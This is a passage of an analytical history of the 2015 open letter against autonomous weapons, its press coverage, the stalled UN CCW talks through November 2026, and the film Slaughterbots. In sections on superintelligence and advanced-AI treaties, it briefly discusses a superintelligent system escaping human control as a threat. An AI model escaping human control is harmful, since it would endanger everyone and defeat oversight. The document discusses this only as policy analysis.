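The letter kept gaining signatures, so published counts differ widely by date. On 28 July 2015 the Associated Press counted 700 researchers and more than 600 other experts, in a report R&D World published as *Say no to Skynet* (2015). A day later Tegmark put the figures at over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 others. By 15 January 2016, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 3,037 researchers and more than 17,000 others had signed. In 2022 Russell gave figures of 4,667 researchers and nearly 27,000 others in *Issues in Science and Technology*. The total on FLI's website had reached 34,378 by May 2026.

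Researchers made up just over half of the signatories on the first day and about 15 per cent six months later. The large totals mostly measure how many members of the public found the website. The letter's authority came from particular researchers, including at least 14 current and past presidents of AI and robotics organisations. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed with 21 of his staff.

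Two of the most important signatories were Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook, and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal. Both were pioneers of deep learning, the method behind most modern AI. A Popular Science writer who had interviewed them for an earlier article about fear of AI found that they considered it largely irrelevant and bad for the field. Bengio also worried that people who believed in an AI apocalypse might attack researchers. So neither would probably have signed a warning about superintelligence in 2015, though Bengio had changed his mind by 2023.

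Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak is a less certain case. He had warned about AI, but by July he was saying that robots would be good for humans and look after them like family pets. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who also signed, thought it was an interesting question whether machines might become too powerful to turn off. He expected largely good results, according to the BBC's *Killer robots*.

LeCun, Bengio and Horvitz had all signed the January letter too, so leaving out superintelligence may not be what won over the sceptics. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two of the best-known people warning about superintelligence, had also signed the January letter. People who disagreed about the long-term danger could evidently sign the same text if it was mild enough.

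But the January letter only asked for more research, which few AI researchers oppose, while the July letter asked governments for a ban. A fairer comparison would be with a letter asking governments to restrict AI because it might take over, but nobody circulated one in 2015. What LeCun and Bengio said in their interviews is good evidence that some leading signatories would not have signed such a letter, but it is impossible to know how many.

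### Musk and Hawking in the press

Musk and Hawking brought the letter a great deal of publicity. They were also two of the most famous people to have warned that AI might destroy humanity. Musk had called AI "our biggest existential threat", and Hawking had said that full AI could "spell the end of the human race". Many journalists mentioned these warnings in their stories about the letter.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots published a list of the articles, *Media Coverage on Killer Robots* (2015), compiled by Robert Pattillo, an intern at Human Rights Watch. It contains 1,821 entries from 10 July to 25 August in some 40 languages, including 594 in English and 326 in Spanish. The total slightly overstates coverage of the letter, because many entries are reprints of the same wire stories and some are about a question-and-answer session Hawking held on Reddit that week.

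Of the English headlines about the letter that Pattillo dated to 27 July, the first day of coverage, 14 mention an arms race. About half a dozen mention Skynet, Terminators, machines taking over or the destruction of humanity. LiveScience ran "Ban Killer Robots Before They Take Over", and The Register ran "ROBOTS will KILL US ALL". Most of the headlines name Musk or Hawking. The letter's main message therefore came across, but often under the names of two people whom the public associated with warnings about superintelligence.

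Many articles also turned from weapons to human extinction. The Guardian illustrated its story with a still from a Terminator film and wrote in the caption that the experts wanted to ban autonomous weapons "as depicted within the Terminator sci-fi franchise". In Transcend Media Service's copy, *Musk, Wozniak and Hawking Urge Ban on Warfare AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2015), the story recalled Musk's and Hawking's warnings about the human race near the end. The BBC similarly moved from the letter to an interview in which Hawking had said that AI would supersede humans because biological evolution is so slow. LiveScience's article, which also ran as The Christian Science Monitor's *Musk, Hawking*, mentioned *The Matrix*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and the January letter. GBH carried an NPR report that treated the July letter as a more forceful version of the January one.

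Other journalists kept the two subjects apart. NPR's interviewer began with the familiar story of a machine that turns on its maker, then told listeners that the signatories were warning of "a much more likely problem". Digital Trends' *Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak call for autonomous weapon ban* made a similar distinction. Huddleston's *Elon Musk joins the call for a ban on autonomous weapons* (Fortune, 2015) led with Musk but covered only weapons.

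Like reporters, the organisers sometimes connected autonomous weapons with broader warnings about AI. *Open letter*, Walsh's article in The Conversation announcing the letter, mentioned in its third paragraph that Musk, Hawking and Wozniak had warned of the dangers AI posed to mankind, and joked about Wozniak's view that people would become the robots' pets.

The famous signatories also made the letter easier to criticize. Vice's *Or Maybe We Shouldn’t Ban Killer Robots* called Musk a "noted AI doomsayer" and described the letter as a call for a ban on evil robots. Popular Science dismissed Musk's and Hawking's fears as shrill and unsupported, but took the letter seriously because so many AI researchers had endorsed it. For that writer, at least, keeping superintelligence out of the letter worked. Researchers and journalists could support the ban even if they thought the fear of superintelligence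 was nonsense.

### The objections from Ackerman and Wallace

Evan Ackerman, an editor at the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, published the best-known attack on the letter within days of its release. Gizmodo's *Why the Argument Against a Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Falls Flat* quotes his piece at length. Ackerman thought the letter's most significant assumption was that armed robots were more likely than armed humans to cause "unintended destruction and death". He expected robots to become at least as good as soldiers at recognising enemies, because they could follow rules about whether a target has a weapon, whether it is pointed at them and whether anyone has fired it. He argued that a self-driving car is worth having even if it is only slightly safer than a human driver, and that people might similarly be obliged to build armed robots if these could reduce casualties.

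This was a reply to the Campaign's old argument about civilians, not to the letter, which was concerned with deliberate destruction. Russell addressed the same point on NPR on 28 July, saying that even if engineers made the weapons more accurate, an arms race would put millions or even billions of them on sale cheaply.

Ackerman's more serious objection was that a ban could not work, because companies would go on improving small drones for deliveries and other civilian purposes, and the same improvements would make better weapons. The open letter supported part of this argument. It described autonomous weapons as dangerous because they needed no materials that were hard to get, which would also make it hard for governments to stop anyone from making them.

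In his launch article, Walsh had already conceded that a ban would not stop the technology, and that a few lines of code could turn an autonomous car into a weapon. He pointed to blinding lasers, which governments banned in 1995 under a protocol that took effect in 1998. Doctors still use similar lasers on people's eyes, but no arms company sells lasers for blinding soldiers. He argued that a ban would stigmatize autonomous weapons in the same way, and that terrorists would have to build their own because they could not buy them. This is a reasonable answer about mass production, the authors' main fear. It is less reassuring about a government that wants the weapons badly enough to ignore the stigma, and armies have more use for autonomous weapons than for blinding lasers.

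Walsh gave Galliott a similar answer when Galliott called UN bans virtually useless. Walsh noted that landmines were already in use when governments banned them, and that states had since destroyed 46 million. He also complained that Galliott had never said where an arms race would end. Ackerman's argument has the same gap, since he described how one well-designed robot would behave in battle but not what would happen once every army and militia had thousands of them.

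Sam Wallace, a former US army officer, called the proposed ban "unrealistic and dangerous". Tegmark (2015), in *Wallace defends AI weapons*, reported that he had written a response with Russell and Walsh, and thanked Wallace for making his arguments in public, where people could discuss them. Ackerman also objected that a ban was unrealistic. The word "dangerous" suggests a further objection, that countries that obeyed a ban might face enemies that had not. Russell had told NPR that a treaty would remove this worry, because no country would have to fear that others were gaining an advantage. But he added that countries would need to trust one another enough to agree to it, and someone like Wallace would doubt that they could.

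Ackerman and Wallace both criticised the letter as a proposal about weapons. The letter succeeded in this respect, because its authors could argue about arms control without first defending the idea of superintelligence.

### The cost of leaving out superintelligence

The letter did nothing to explain why FLI worried about AI in general. It attributed the danger to terrorists, dictators and arms races, and presented the rest of AI as a benefit to humanity that a few weapons might spoil. A reader could reasonably conclude that AI would be safe as long as governments kept it out of the wrong hands. Walsh came close to saying so in his launch article, where he wrote that almost every technology can be used for good or bad and that "AI is no different". People who fear an AI takeover think AI is different in this respect, because a system might do something that none of its users chose.

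The letter's arms-race argument applies to superintelligence at least as much as to autonomous weapons. If countries or companies race to build more capable AI, each has a reason to skip the research that FLI had asked for in January, for fear that a rival will get there first. The letter did not make this connection, and only later did FLI present a weapons treaty as practice for governing AI.

At least one signatory did connect the letter to superintelligence. George Dvorsky, who had signed both letters, wrote in Gizmodo that Ackerman had ignored the words "beyond meaningful human control". Dvorsky argued that once AI surpassed human intelligence, rival systems would try to outwit each other at speeds that people could not follow. He called this "exactly the kind of AI arms race" that the signatories wanted to avoid. Bengio and LeCun probably did not sign with that in mind. Article 36 had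 meant "meaningful human control" to apply to the use of force, but the letter did not define the phrase, so Dvorsky could read it as control over AI itself.

Leaving superintelligence out of the letter would have done little harm if the public had heard only about weapons, since FLI could have explained it on another occasion. But people heard about extinction anyway, from the paragraphs about Hawking and the pictures of Terminators, without any of the reasoning behind it. When the news agency AFP asked Ricardo Rodriguez, an AI researcher at the University of Buenos Aires, about the letter, he said that Hawking believed in a coming robot apocalypse, whereas "we are far from making killer military robots" (*No sci-fi joke*, 2015). He combined and dismissed the two fears that the letter was meant to keep separate.

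## The choice of a UN convention that works by consensus

In a 2015 open letter, researchers called for a ban on autonomous weapons but did not say who should negotiate it. Governments had already been discussing the weapons for a year in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where decisions require consensus, so any one member can block them. More than a decade later, those discussions continue and there is still no treaty.

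### How the subject came to the CCW

Angela Kane was the UN's High Representative for Disarmament when Christof Heyns published his report on lethal robots in 2013. *Issues in Science and Technology* later published her account of what followed in *Deliberating Autonomous Weapons*, a set of replies to Russell's 2022 essay. Arms control officials did not usually read human rights reports like Heyns's, so Kane brought it to governments' attention. They were interested, but the discussions needed a "home". The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) already had a protocol against blinding lasers, and Kane wrote that everyone thought it was "a perfect fit".

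The protocol on blinding lasers was a useful precedent because it banned them before they were in widespread use, and opponents of a ban on autonomous weapons kept saying that such weapons did not exist yet. In 2026 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) was still citing the protocol as evidence that acting early is worthwhile.

Another advantage of the CCW is that the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel all belong to it, so a ban they accepted would cover many of the armies most likely to build autonomous weapons. None of the five has joined the treaty against landmines. The disadvantage is that each of them can veto anything the CCW does.

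At first the veto mattered little, because delegates spent most of the meetings learning about autonomous weapons. Governments held three informal meetings of experts between 2014 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Kane remembers that few delegates knew the subject and that Russell patiently answered many questions. A speaker from the AI company DeepMind decided that a 30-minute slot was not worth the trip to Geneva.

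### The company founders' letter of 2017

In August 2017 the founders of more than 100 robotics and AI companies, including Elon Musk, addressed an open letter to the CCW. They wrote that they felt especially responsible because others might turn their technology into weapons. They welcomed the new Group of Governmental Experts but regretted that the UN had cancelled its first meeting, due to start that month, because a few states had not paid their contributions. They asked the convention's members to find a way to protect everyone from the dangers of autonomous weapons.

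The political scientists Horowitz and Macdonald (2017) noted in *Will Killer Robots Be Banned?* that this letter did not explicitly call for a ban, as the 2015 letter had. The omission suited the CCW, where a ban needed the consent of governments that opposed one, but it left the letter with very few requests that a government could refuse. The letter also did not mention the consensus rule.

The Group finally met in November 2017. Rosert and Sauer (2020) observed in *How (not) to stop the killer robots* that the CCW's members repeatedly told the Group only to discuss the subject and report back, never to prepare for negotiations. The founders had drawn attention to the talks but had not changed the Group's mandate.

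### How one state can stop a treaty

A treaty on autonomous weapons would take the form of a new protocol to the CCW, and its supporters would have to get past the consensus rule several times:

1. The CCW's members agree on a mandate, which tells the Group of Governmental Experts what to work on.
2. The Group drafts a text and adopts a report.
3. The members meet again, agree on an agenda, and decide whether to authorise negotiations.
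4. The negotiators agree on the protocol.

A single objection at any of these points is enough to block a proposal, but the objecting state rarely has to go that far. It can hold out for weaker wording, and the supporters will usually give in, because the old mandate is about to expire and the talks will stop without a new one. The states that care least about the talks therefore have the strongest bargaining position.

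The mandates have changed very slowly as a result. In 2019 the members let the Group consider "aspects of the normative and operational framework", which Rosert and Sauer regarded as a minimal advance. In December 2021 they could not agree on how to proceed. According to Kane, 23 states then warned that the CCW had to produce a substantive outcome to remain a viable forum.

The 2023 mandate went further by requiring the Group to formulate "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2025). Diplomats use "instrument" for any formal agreement, so the Group was to write the parts of an agreement without deciding whether it would be a treaty. The Group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript.

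The members did not always spend long on the subject. Their annual meeting in 2025 lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, which publishes reports on disarmament meetings. Delegates skipped the general debate and went straight to the draft of the final report.

There is a reasonable case for the consensus rule, because a protocol that every major military power accepts will probably do more good than one that those powers voted against and intend to ignore. However, Rosert and Sauer point out that consensus is a tradition in Geneva rather than a requirement of the convention, and members could in theory decide by majority vote.

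### Blinding lasers, landmines and autonomous weapons

Rosert and Sauer compared the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots with the efforts that led to bans on blinding lasers and landmines. The table summarises their comparison and updates the last outcome.

| | Blinding lasers | Landmines | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Framing** | Blinding soldiers is cruel and causes unnecessary suffering | Mines maim civilians and keep farmers off their land | Machines cannot tell civilians from soldiers |
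| **Coalition** | Sweden, Switzerland and the ICRC, later with Human Rights Watch and France | Over 1,000 organisations, the ICRC, and governments including Canada and Belgium | 160 organisations and 30 states, mostly from the Global South (in 2020) |
| **Venue** | CCW | CCW, then separate talks led by Canada | CCW |
| **Outcome** | Ban in 1995, before armies widely adopted the weapons | Ban in 1997, without the United States, Russia, China or India | No treaty by December 2026 |

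Rosert and Sauer concluded that the Campaign had copied its predecessors too closely. A landmine is a recognisable object that causes a characteristic injury, whereas autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon. An autonomous drone may look exactly like a remotely piloted one from the outside. The phrase "killer robots" was simple and dramatic, but it made the weapons sound futuristic and therefore like a less urgent problem.

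They made three recommendations:

- Rely mainly on the argument from human dignity, which they had defended the year before.
- Ask for a legal duty to keep weapons under human control, instead of a ban on a category of weapons that is hard to define.
- Stay in the CCW, but challenge the tradition of consensus and lobby for a majority vote.

The idea of a duty of human control has gained support. The Campaign had begun to adopt it by 2019, and the draft before the Group in March 2026 proposed "context appropriate human judgment and control", according to Al-Monitor (2026). But a duty can become weaker as more governments accept it. *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a Stop Killer Robots briefing for governments, complained that states were increasingly talking about compliance with existing law and risked playing down the broader importance of human control.

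The proposal for majority voting has not been tested. States that benefit from consensus would have to accept losing votes, and they might ignore the results. But unlike leaving the CCW, majority voting would keep the military powers in the negotiations.

Rosert and Sauer acknowledged that from three cases they could identify what the successful efforts had in common, but not which of those shared factors mattered most.

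The blinding-laser ban was also a weaker precedent than it seemed in 2013. The ICRC prepared for it with four meetings of technical, medical and legal experts between 1989 and 1991, and concentrated on persuading governments in private instead of shaming them in public. The United States at first opposed a ban and later became one of its main supporters. Even then, France and Germany wanted to forbid blinding as a method of warfare, while the United States and Britain wanted to forbid only weapons designed to cause permanent blindness, and the American position prevailed in a closed meeting.

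As a result, armies gave up one cruel use of lasers but could still use them to measure distances and guide bombs. A similar ban on autonomous weapons might cover only machines designed to hunt people. Stop Killer Robots now asks for roughly this, along with rules for other autonomous weapons. But an army that wants to use autonomous weapons against infantry would give up much more than it did with lasers.

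In November 2017, days before the Group's first meeting, Horowitz and Macdonald had also warned against expecting a repeat of the landmine campaign's success. They found the two campaigns very similar but saw three important differences.

One difference from the landmine campaign was that everybody knew what a landmine was. States agreed to ban landmines first and settled the definition later, but they would almost certainly need to define autonomous weapons before agreeing to ban them. The British government counted only systems with advanced cognitive abilities as autonomous, which would exclude weapons that other governments considered autonomous. Another difference was that autonomous weapons had no victims. Horowitz and Macdonald thought the most important difference might be military value. Major armies no longer needed landmines much by the 1990s, but they might find autonomous weapons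 very useful against swarms of missiles or where an enemy was jamming their communications.

### Whether campaigners stayed in Geneva too long

Landmine campaigners spent far less time on the CCW. After a review conference there in 1995 and 1996 produced only weak restrictions, Canada launched separate talks, which led to a treaty 14 months later. In those talks, governments could take decisions by a two-thirds majority. Only governments that explicitly supported a ban had full voting rights, though others could attend as observers.

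The campaign against cluster munitions had less support than one might expect when it left the CCW. Only 25 states backed a Swedish declaration on the subject when a review conference ended without agreement. Norway invited governments to Oslo anyway, although some feared that too few would come, and those talks also led to a treaty. By 2020, 30 states supported the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, so it arguably had enough support to leave the CCW then.

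Rosert and Sauer advised against leaving the convention to negotiate a ban elsewhere. Several European countries had supported the cluster-munition talks, but Austria was the only European Union member among the 30 states that wanted to ban autonomous weapons. Norway and Canada, which had led earlier efforts, were fairly quiet, and no government was ready to take the lead. Rosert and Sauer also cited a rule of thumb from political science that a new norm begins to spread by itself once about a third of all states accept it, including some influential ones, and 30 states was about half that number.

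This was a good argument in 2020, but it weakened as support grew. By August 2026 Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of a legally binding instrument, about two-thirds of the world's states. In September Lex International, a Geneva group that funds work on international law, said that Brazil, Ireland and Norway were leading the effort to start negotiations, according to Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*. Campaigners were probably right to stay in the CCW in 2020, but staying for another six years is harder to defend.

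The delay hurt the campaign because the weapons began to appear on the battlefield in the meantime. In 2017 Horowitz and Macdonald called the weapons' military usefulness uncertain. By 2026 Stop Killer Robots was telling governments that armies were deploying them, for example in Ukraine. Victims might make it easier to win public support, as they did with landmines. But generals will fight harder to keep a weapon their troops already depend on.

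Not all campaigners insisted on Geneva, however. In its August briefing, Stop Killer Robots told governments that starting negotiations mattered more than the exact route or forum. By then it had also found a way around the consensus rule without leaving the CCW. Under Article 8 of the convention, any state can propose a new protocol in writing. The UN Secretary-General must then ask all the members for their views, and if a majority (at least 65 of the 128) agree, a negotiating conference takes place. States outside the convention could also attend.

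Judging by stated support, the majority for this already exists. Human Rights Watch (2026) reported in September that 76 states, 70 of them members of the CCW, supported moving to negotiations. But some of these governments may support negotiations only if the United States and Russia take part. Stop Killer Robots also explained how a majority could call a conference, but not how the conference would make decisions. If it required consensus, the same states could attend and block an agreement there.

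### The General Assembly and the 2026 deadline

The UN General Assembly is the easiest place to see how many governments are dissatisfied, because every member has a vote and none has a veto. Its resolutions are not binding. In 2025, 156 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots.

This number overstates the support for a treaty. A government can vote for a resolution that expresses concern without promising to negotiate, and fewer have been willing to go further. In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries that had said they wanted a binding instrument. Human Rights Watch counted 76 in September that were ready to start negotiating one. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the count halfway through the November conference. That count includes states that were merely open to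 negotiating, according to the legal news service Jurist. Reuters also reported support from "some 100 states", in The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026).

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, wanted a legally binding agreement by the end of 2026, when he leaves office. In March the chair of the Group of Governmental Experts, the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, said that governments would realistically miss this deadline. He pointed out that the deadline was not part of the Geneva talks' remit, and that even non-binding elements were hard to agree on. The deadline put pressure on governments that already wanted a treaty, but the others had never accepted it.

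### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's members met for their Seventh Review Conference on 16 November 2026. The Group's mandate was ending, so the members had to decide what would replace it. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding treaty. They wanted to finish within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of reporting by the Guardian.

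Magnus Løvold of Lex International, who followed the conference closely, writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that Russia threw it into disarray on the Monday by blocking the agenda. By Friday the delegates were considering a draft that did not mention a treaty and only asked states to "progressively develop further rules and other possible measures". Russia kept raising objections and proposing small amendments, as Reuters reported in The Straits Times, and the meeting ran past its deadline and through the night.

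Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", so the delegates agreed on a text under which the Group of Governmental Experts will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. States will decide whether the instrument should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework only after the group has finished drafting it, and that decision will presumably need consensus too.

The supporters' weak bargaining position was plain on the last day. Brazil was one of the seven states that had asked for a treaty, and its ambassador, Frederico Meyer, told Reuters that "we cannot leave the table with empty hands" and that having no deal would be terrible. Opponents know that a government that thinks this way will accept almost any text in the end.

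Participants disagreed about how bad the result was. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, and his government defended it as a "significant step forward" after more than ten years. The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. FLI's Max Tegmark blamed the consensus principle for "an empty agreement that will drag out discussions for years".

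Thöni's defence has some merit. The Group's 2023 mandate was to write elements of an instrument, and its new mandate is to write the instrument itself. If Russia and the United States changed their minds by 2028, a text would be ready for them to sign. But they could also let the experts work for two years and then insist on a voluntary framework.

Reuters listed the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of legally binding rules. At the conference, the United States said it preferred voluntary norms, according to Jurist, while Russia argued that the existing law of war already covers autonomous weapons. Most governments replied that this law was not designed for machines that choose targets.

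China's position is harder to establish. In 2018 campaigners said that it would accept a ban on using autonomous weapons but not on developing them, according to PTV News' *Call growing for treaty to ban killer robots*. Rosert and Sauer noted that observers had read its signals the same way. In September 2026 Lex International listed the United States, Russia, India and Israel as the key opponents of negotiations, but not China. China's absence from the list does not mean it would sign a strong treaty. If a treaty banned only the use of the weapons, China could keep building them and have them ready for a war.

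The consensus rule also makes it hard to tell how strongly each government objects. Once Russia had refused to negotiate, the United States, India and Israel did not need to cast their own vetoes. Governments with doubts could even speak in favour of a treaty, knowing it would not pass.

### Two explanations for the missing treaty

Campaigners mostly blame the lack of a treaty on the CCW's consensus rule, which lets a few governments block what campaigners say a large majority wants. The best evidence for this view is the landmine and cluster-munition treaties, which governments agreed on soon after moving negotiations outside the CCW.

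Horowitz and Macdonald instead emphasised the weapons' military value. If a government thinks it may need autonomous weapons to win a war, it will refuse to give them up in any forum. Robert Trager, a political scientist who replied to Russell alongside Kane, similarly argued that major powers generally do not give up important military technologies for which they have no substitute.

The CCW's tradition of consensus is only part of the reason there is no treaty on autonomous weapons. Governments negotiated the ban on blinding lasers in the CCW under the same tradition, and it passed because the United States, which could have stopped it, had come to support it. Consensus prevents a treaty only when some member is determined to prevent one, so the venue cannot explain why Russia and the United States object to a treaty on autonomous weapons.

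The landmine treaty shows that a treaty can achieve a good deal without the major powers. This makes it harder to blame the failure to ban autonomous weapons on their military value alone. Russia, China and India took no part in the landmine negotiations, and the United States tried to weaken the treaty, but the other governments adopted it anyway. Rosert and Sauer report that it has almost ended the trade in landmines and that even states outside it now largely comply. Horowitz and Macdonald put the world's stockpile in 2017 at around 50 million mines, down from 100 million in the 1990s.

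Military value also depends partly on what people believe. Horowitz and Macdonald thought that newer technology had made landmines less necessary. Rosert and Sauer stressed that armies had considered mines indispensable, and that campaigners helped change this view with studies finding that mines had little effect on the outcome of wars. Both are probably right, since a general is more easily convinced that a weapon is useless when a better one is available. Armies now have examples of autonomous weapons from real wars, which makes it harder to persuade them with an appeal to self-interest like Russell's in 2015.

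In March 2026 Al-Monitor reported that European countries had withdrawn from the landmine treaty because of threats from Russia. These countries had accepted the ban for years. They left because they had come to think they were more likely to need landmines, not because of any change in the forum that produced the treaty.

The venue largely explains why there is no treaty at all, and the weapons' military value largely explains why the strongest armies would stay out of one. If supporters had left the CCW a few years ago, they would probably have a treaty now, but probably without Russia and the United States. The value of such a treaty is uncertain. It might make autonomous weapons disreputable, as happened with landmines, but no nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty against nuclear weapons that non-nuclear states adopted in 2017.

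### What the explanations imply for a treaty on advanced AI

If the venue was the main obstacle, people who want a treaty on advanced AI should avoid any body where every state has a veto. A group of willing governments could start negotiating by themselves and let others join later, as Canada did with landmines.

A treaty among only the countries willing to join would work much less well against a takeover by AI than against landmines. Every country that gives up landmines makes some people safer, even if its neighbours keep theirs. But if one country outside a treaty builds a superintelligent system that escapes human control, the treaty's members are in as much danger as everyone else. A treaty without the United States and China would not cover the leading developers. Having many other members would not make up for that unless they could withhold something the developers needed.

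The small number of leading developers has another advantage. Landmines are easy to make, so a ban has to cover many countries to be effective. Only a few governments would have to agree at first on limits for the most advanced AI, and they could do so without a meeting of 128 states. But any of them could still refuse, so each would have a veto in practice, whatever the rules said.

If military value was the main obstacle, the outlook for an agreement on advanced AI is worse. Advanced AI is useful for intelligence, cyberattacks, weapons design and most of the civilian economy, so governments have more reason to want it than they had to want autonomous weapons. It also has little in common with lasers, where armies could give up blinding weapons and keep the technology's other uses. Negotiating in a different forum would not remove these obstacles.

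However, an army gains nothing from a superintelligence it cannot control. A government that expected to lose control would therefore have a selfish reason to accept limits, and it could see why its rivals might accept them too without trusting their good intentions. The argument from misuse is weaker, because a drone that terrorists could use is still useful to an army. Loss of control, which FLI's 2015 letter left out, is therefore the danger that could do most to persuade a military power to accept limits.

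A government would agree to limit AI systems that could escape human control only if it believed in the danger before such a system existed, and campaigners against autonomous weapons know how hard it is to ban something that has not yet hurt anyone. Even then, the government might want to get as close to the danger as possible, because a system just short of escaping control would be extremely valuable. Diplomats would then have to define the limit, which they have failed to agree on for drones after more than a decade of talks.

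## The film Slaughterbots and the Terminator image

Governments that opposed a treaty on autonomous weapons could block it in Geneva, but calling the weapons science fiction was an easier way to resist it. Journalists helped them by illustrating stories about the weapons with robots from films, especially the Terminator. In November 2017, Stuart Russell and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) released *Slaughterbots*, a short film that replaced the humanoid robot with a drone about the size of a biscuit.

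### Terminators in the news

The political scientist Charli Carpenter photographed the science-fiction imagery on show in Geneva in May 2014, when the CCW held its first meeting on autonomous weapons. She described the press coverage in *The SkyNet factor* (Good Authority, 2014). The Wall Street Journal ran the headline "It's Judgment Day for Killer Robots at the UN" with a still from *RoboCop*, and Reuters used a picture from *The Terminator*.

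Russell wrote in *Issues in Science and Technology* that pictures of the Terminator misled people in two ways. They made the weapons look imaginary, and they suggested that the danger was the films' computer network, Skynet, becoming conscious and deciding to kill everyone. This leads people to ask whether computers can become conscious, but Russell wanted them to ask who would buy the weapons and what for.

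Even senior defence officials confused the risk from autonomous weapons with the risk of Skynet, according to Russell and three colleagues from FLI: Max Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre and Ariel Conn. The media scholar Jutta Weber quotes a 2018 passage by the four in *Autonomous drone swarms and the contested imaginaries of artificial intelligence* (2023). It describes officials who dismissed the risk from autonomous weapons because their experts thought the "Skynet thing" was unlikely. The four replied that the Skynet risk was "completely unconnected to the risk of humans using autonomous weapons as WMDs", or weapons of mass destruction.

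FLI's 2015 letter had left out the fear of an AI takeover. Now Russell, Tegmark and their colleagues told readers that this fear had nothing to do with weapons. Russell and Tegmark themselves feared a takeover, which they thought could happen without conscious machines. The passage doesn't explain this, so readers could easily conclude that no serious person worried about machines escaping human control.

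Carpenter did not think the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had brought Terminator comparisons on itself by choosing that name. Reporters had used Terminator references since at least 2007, years before the Campaign existed, and disarmament groups had at first turned the roboticists away partly because of the hype. When the groups did take up the issue, they expected the jokes anyway. The veteran campaigner Marc Garlasco told her that science fiction was "the elephant in the room" if nobody mentioned it, so it was better to bring it up and then move on to the real world.

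*Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (Carpenter, 2016) draws on in-depth interviews with leading campaigners and observation of campaign events. Carpenter found that campaigners said "killer robots" to the public but "fully autonomous weapons" to governments. Their mascot was a friendly robot called David Wreckham. At the 2014 meeting, no campaigner mentioned the Terminator in arguments on the floor, but Nils Melzer, an invited expert, opened his slides with a picture from *Terminator 2* to contrast his own "objective" view with "demonizing" the weapons.

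Campaigners have reason to describe their choices as careful, and Carpenter's article defended them. Her observations at the meeting are better evidence because they don't depend on the campaigners' explanations. They suggest that the Terminator was more useful to the Campaign's critics than to the Campaign.

### What the film shows

FLI paid for *Slaughterbots*, and Russell made it with writers and filmmakers at Space Digital, a film and digital effects company. Stewart Sugg directed it from a script by Matt Wood.

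The film has two storylines. In one, the head of an arms company gives a stage presentation in the style of a phone launch. He demonstrates a tiny quadcopter that recognises a face, flies to it and fires an explosive charge into the skull. He tells the audience that a $25 million order buys enough drones to kill half a city, "the bad half". In the other, unknown attackers send swarms of these drones to kill members of the US Congress and university students in several countries. The drones find the students through their social media profiles.

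Russell appears as himself at the end. He tells viewers that the film shows "the results of integrating and militarizing technologies that we already have" and that time to prevent such a future is running out.

All the harm in the film comes from people misusing the drones, and the attacks are terrible because the drones work so well. The film illustrates Russell's argument that autonomous weapons are scalable, and it avoids both of the faults he finds in the Terminator image. Weber praises it for this reason. In her view, Hollywood exaggerates AI's power and so distracts people from what it can already do, whereas the drones in *Slaughterbots* have no consciousness or goals of their own and search for the people their users specify.

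The film premiered at the CCW meeting in November 2017. Weber reports that it drew more than two million clicks within a few days, and Russell recalls that a CNN article called it the most nightmarish and dystopian film of the year. Many of Russell's AI colleagues thought the film's sales pitch was real, but the Russian ambassador angrily asked him why they were discussing science fiction and said such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years.

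Russell also noticed that stills from the film gradually began to replace pictures of the Terminator in articles about autonomous weapons. This is his own impression, but the claim is modest, and it is the effect he had wanted the film to have.

### Scharre's criticism and the reply

Paul Scharre, who had led the Pentagon working group behind the 2012 American directive, criticized the film in IEEE Spectrum on 22 December 2017. He wrote that it worked well as propaganda but "fails miserably" as an argument for a ban. His think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), published the opening of the article as *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017).

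He accepted that engineers could build such drones. What he doubted was the film's picture of governments and terrorists. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes his list of its assumptions:

1. Governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction.
2. There is no effective defence against them.
3. Governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.
4. Terrorists can launch large, coordinated attacks.

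Scharre thought these ranged from questionable to "completely fanciful". He was most scornful of the second. The American government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam and ensnare small drones, and he wrote that something as simple as chicken wire could defeat the ones in the film.

Russell, Aguirre, Conn and Tegmark answered Scharre in IEEE Spectrum in early 2018, in the article where they complained about the "Skynet thing". Russell also defended the film's premise in detail in June 2023, when he testified to the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee. His testimony, recorded in the committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), is relevant to three of Scharre's four points.

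Russell imagined that a mass-produced autonomous weapon might cost as little as a landmine, about £6. A government could then acquire a weapon of mass destruction by buying cheap weapons in bulk, without ever setting out to build one.

When discussing whether the weapons could be kept from terrorists, Russell pointed out that around 100 million AK-47s are in non-government hands, and he expected autonomous weapons to spread as widely. To address whether terrorists could organise a large attack, he relied on the argument about scale that he had made to the CCW in 2015.

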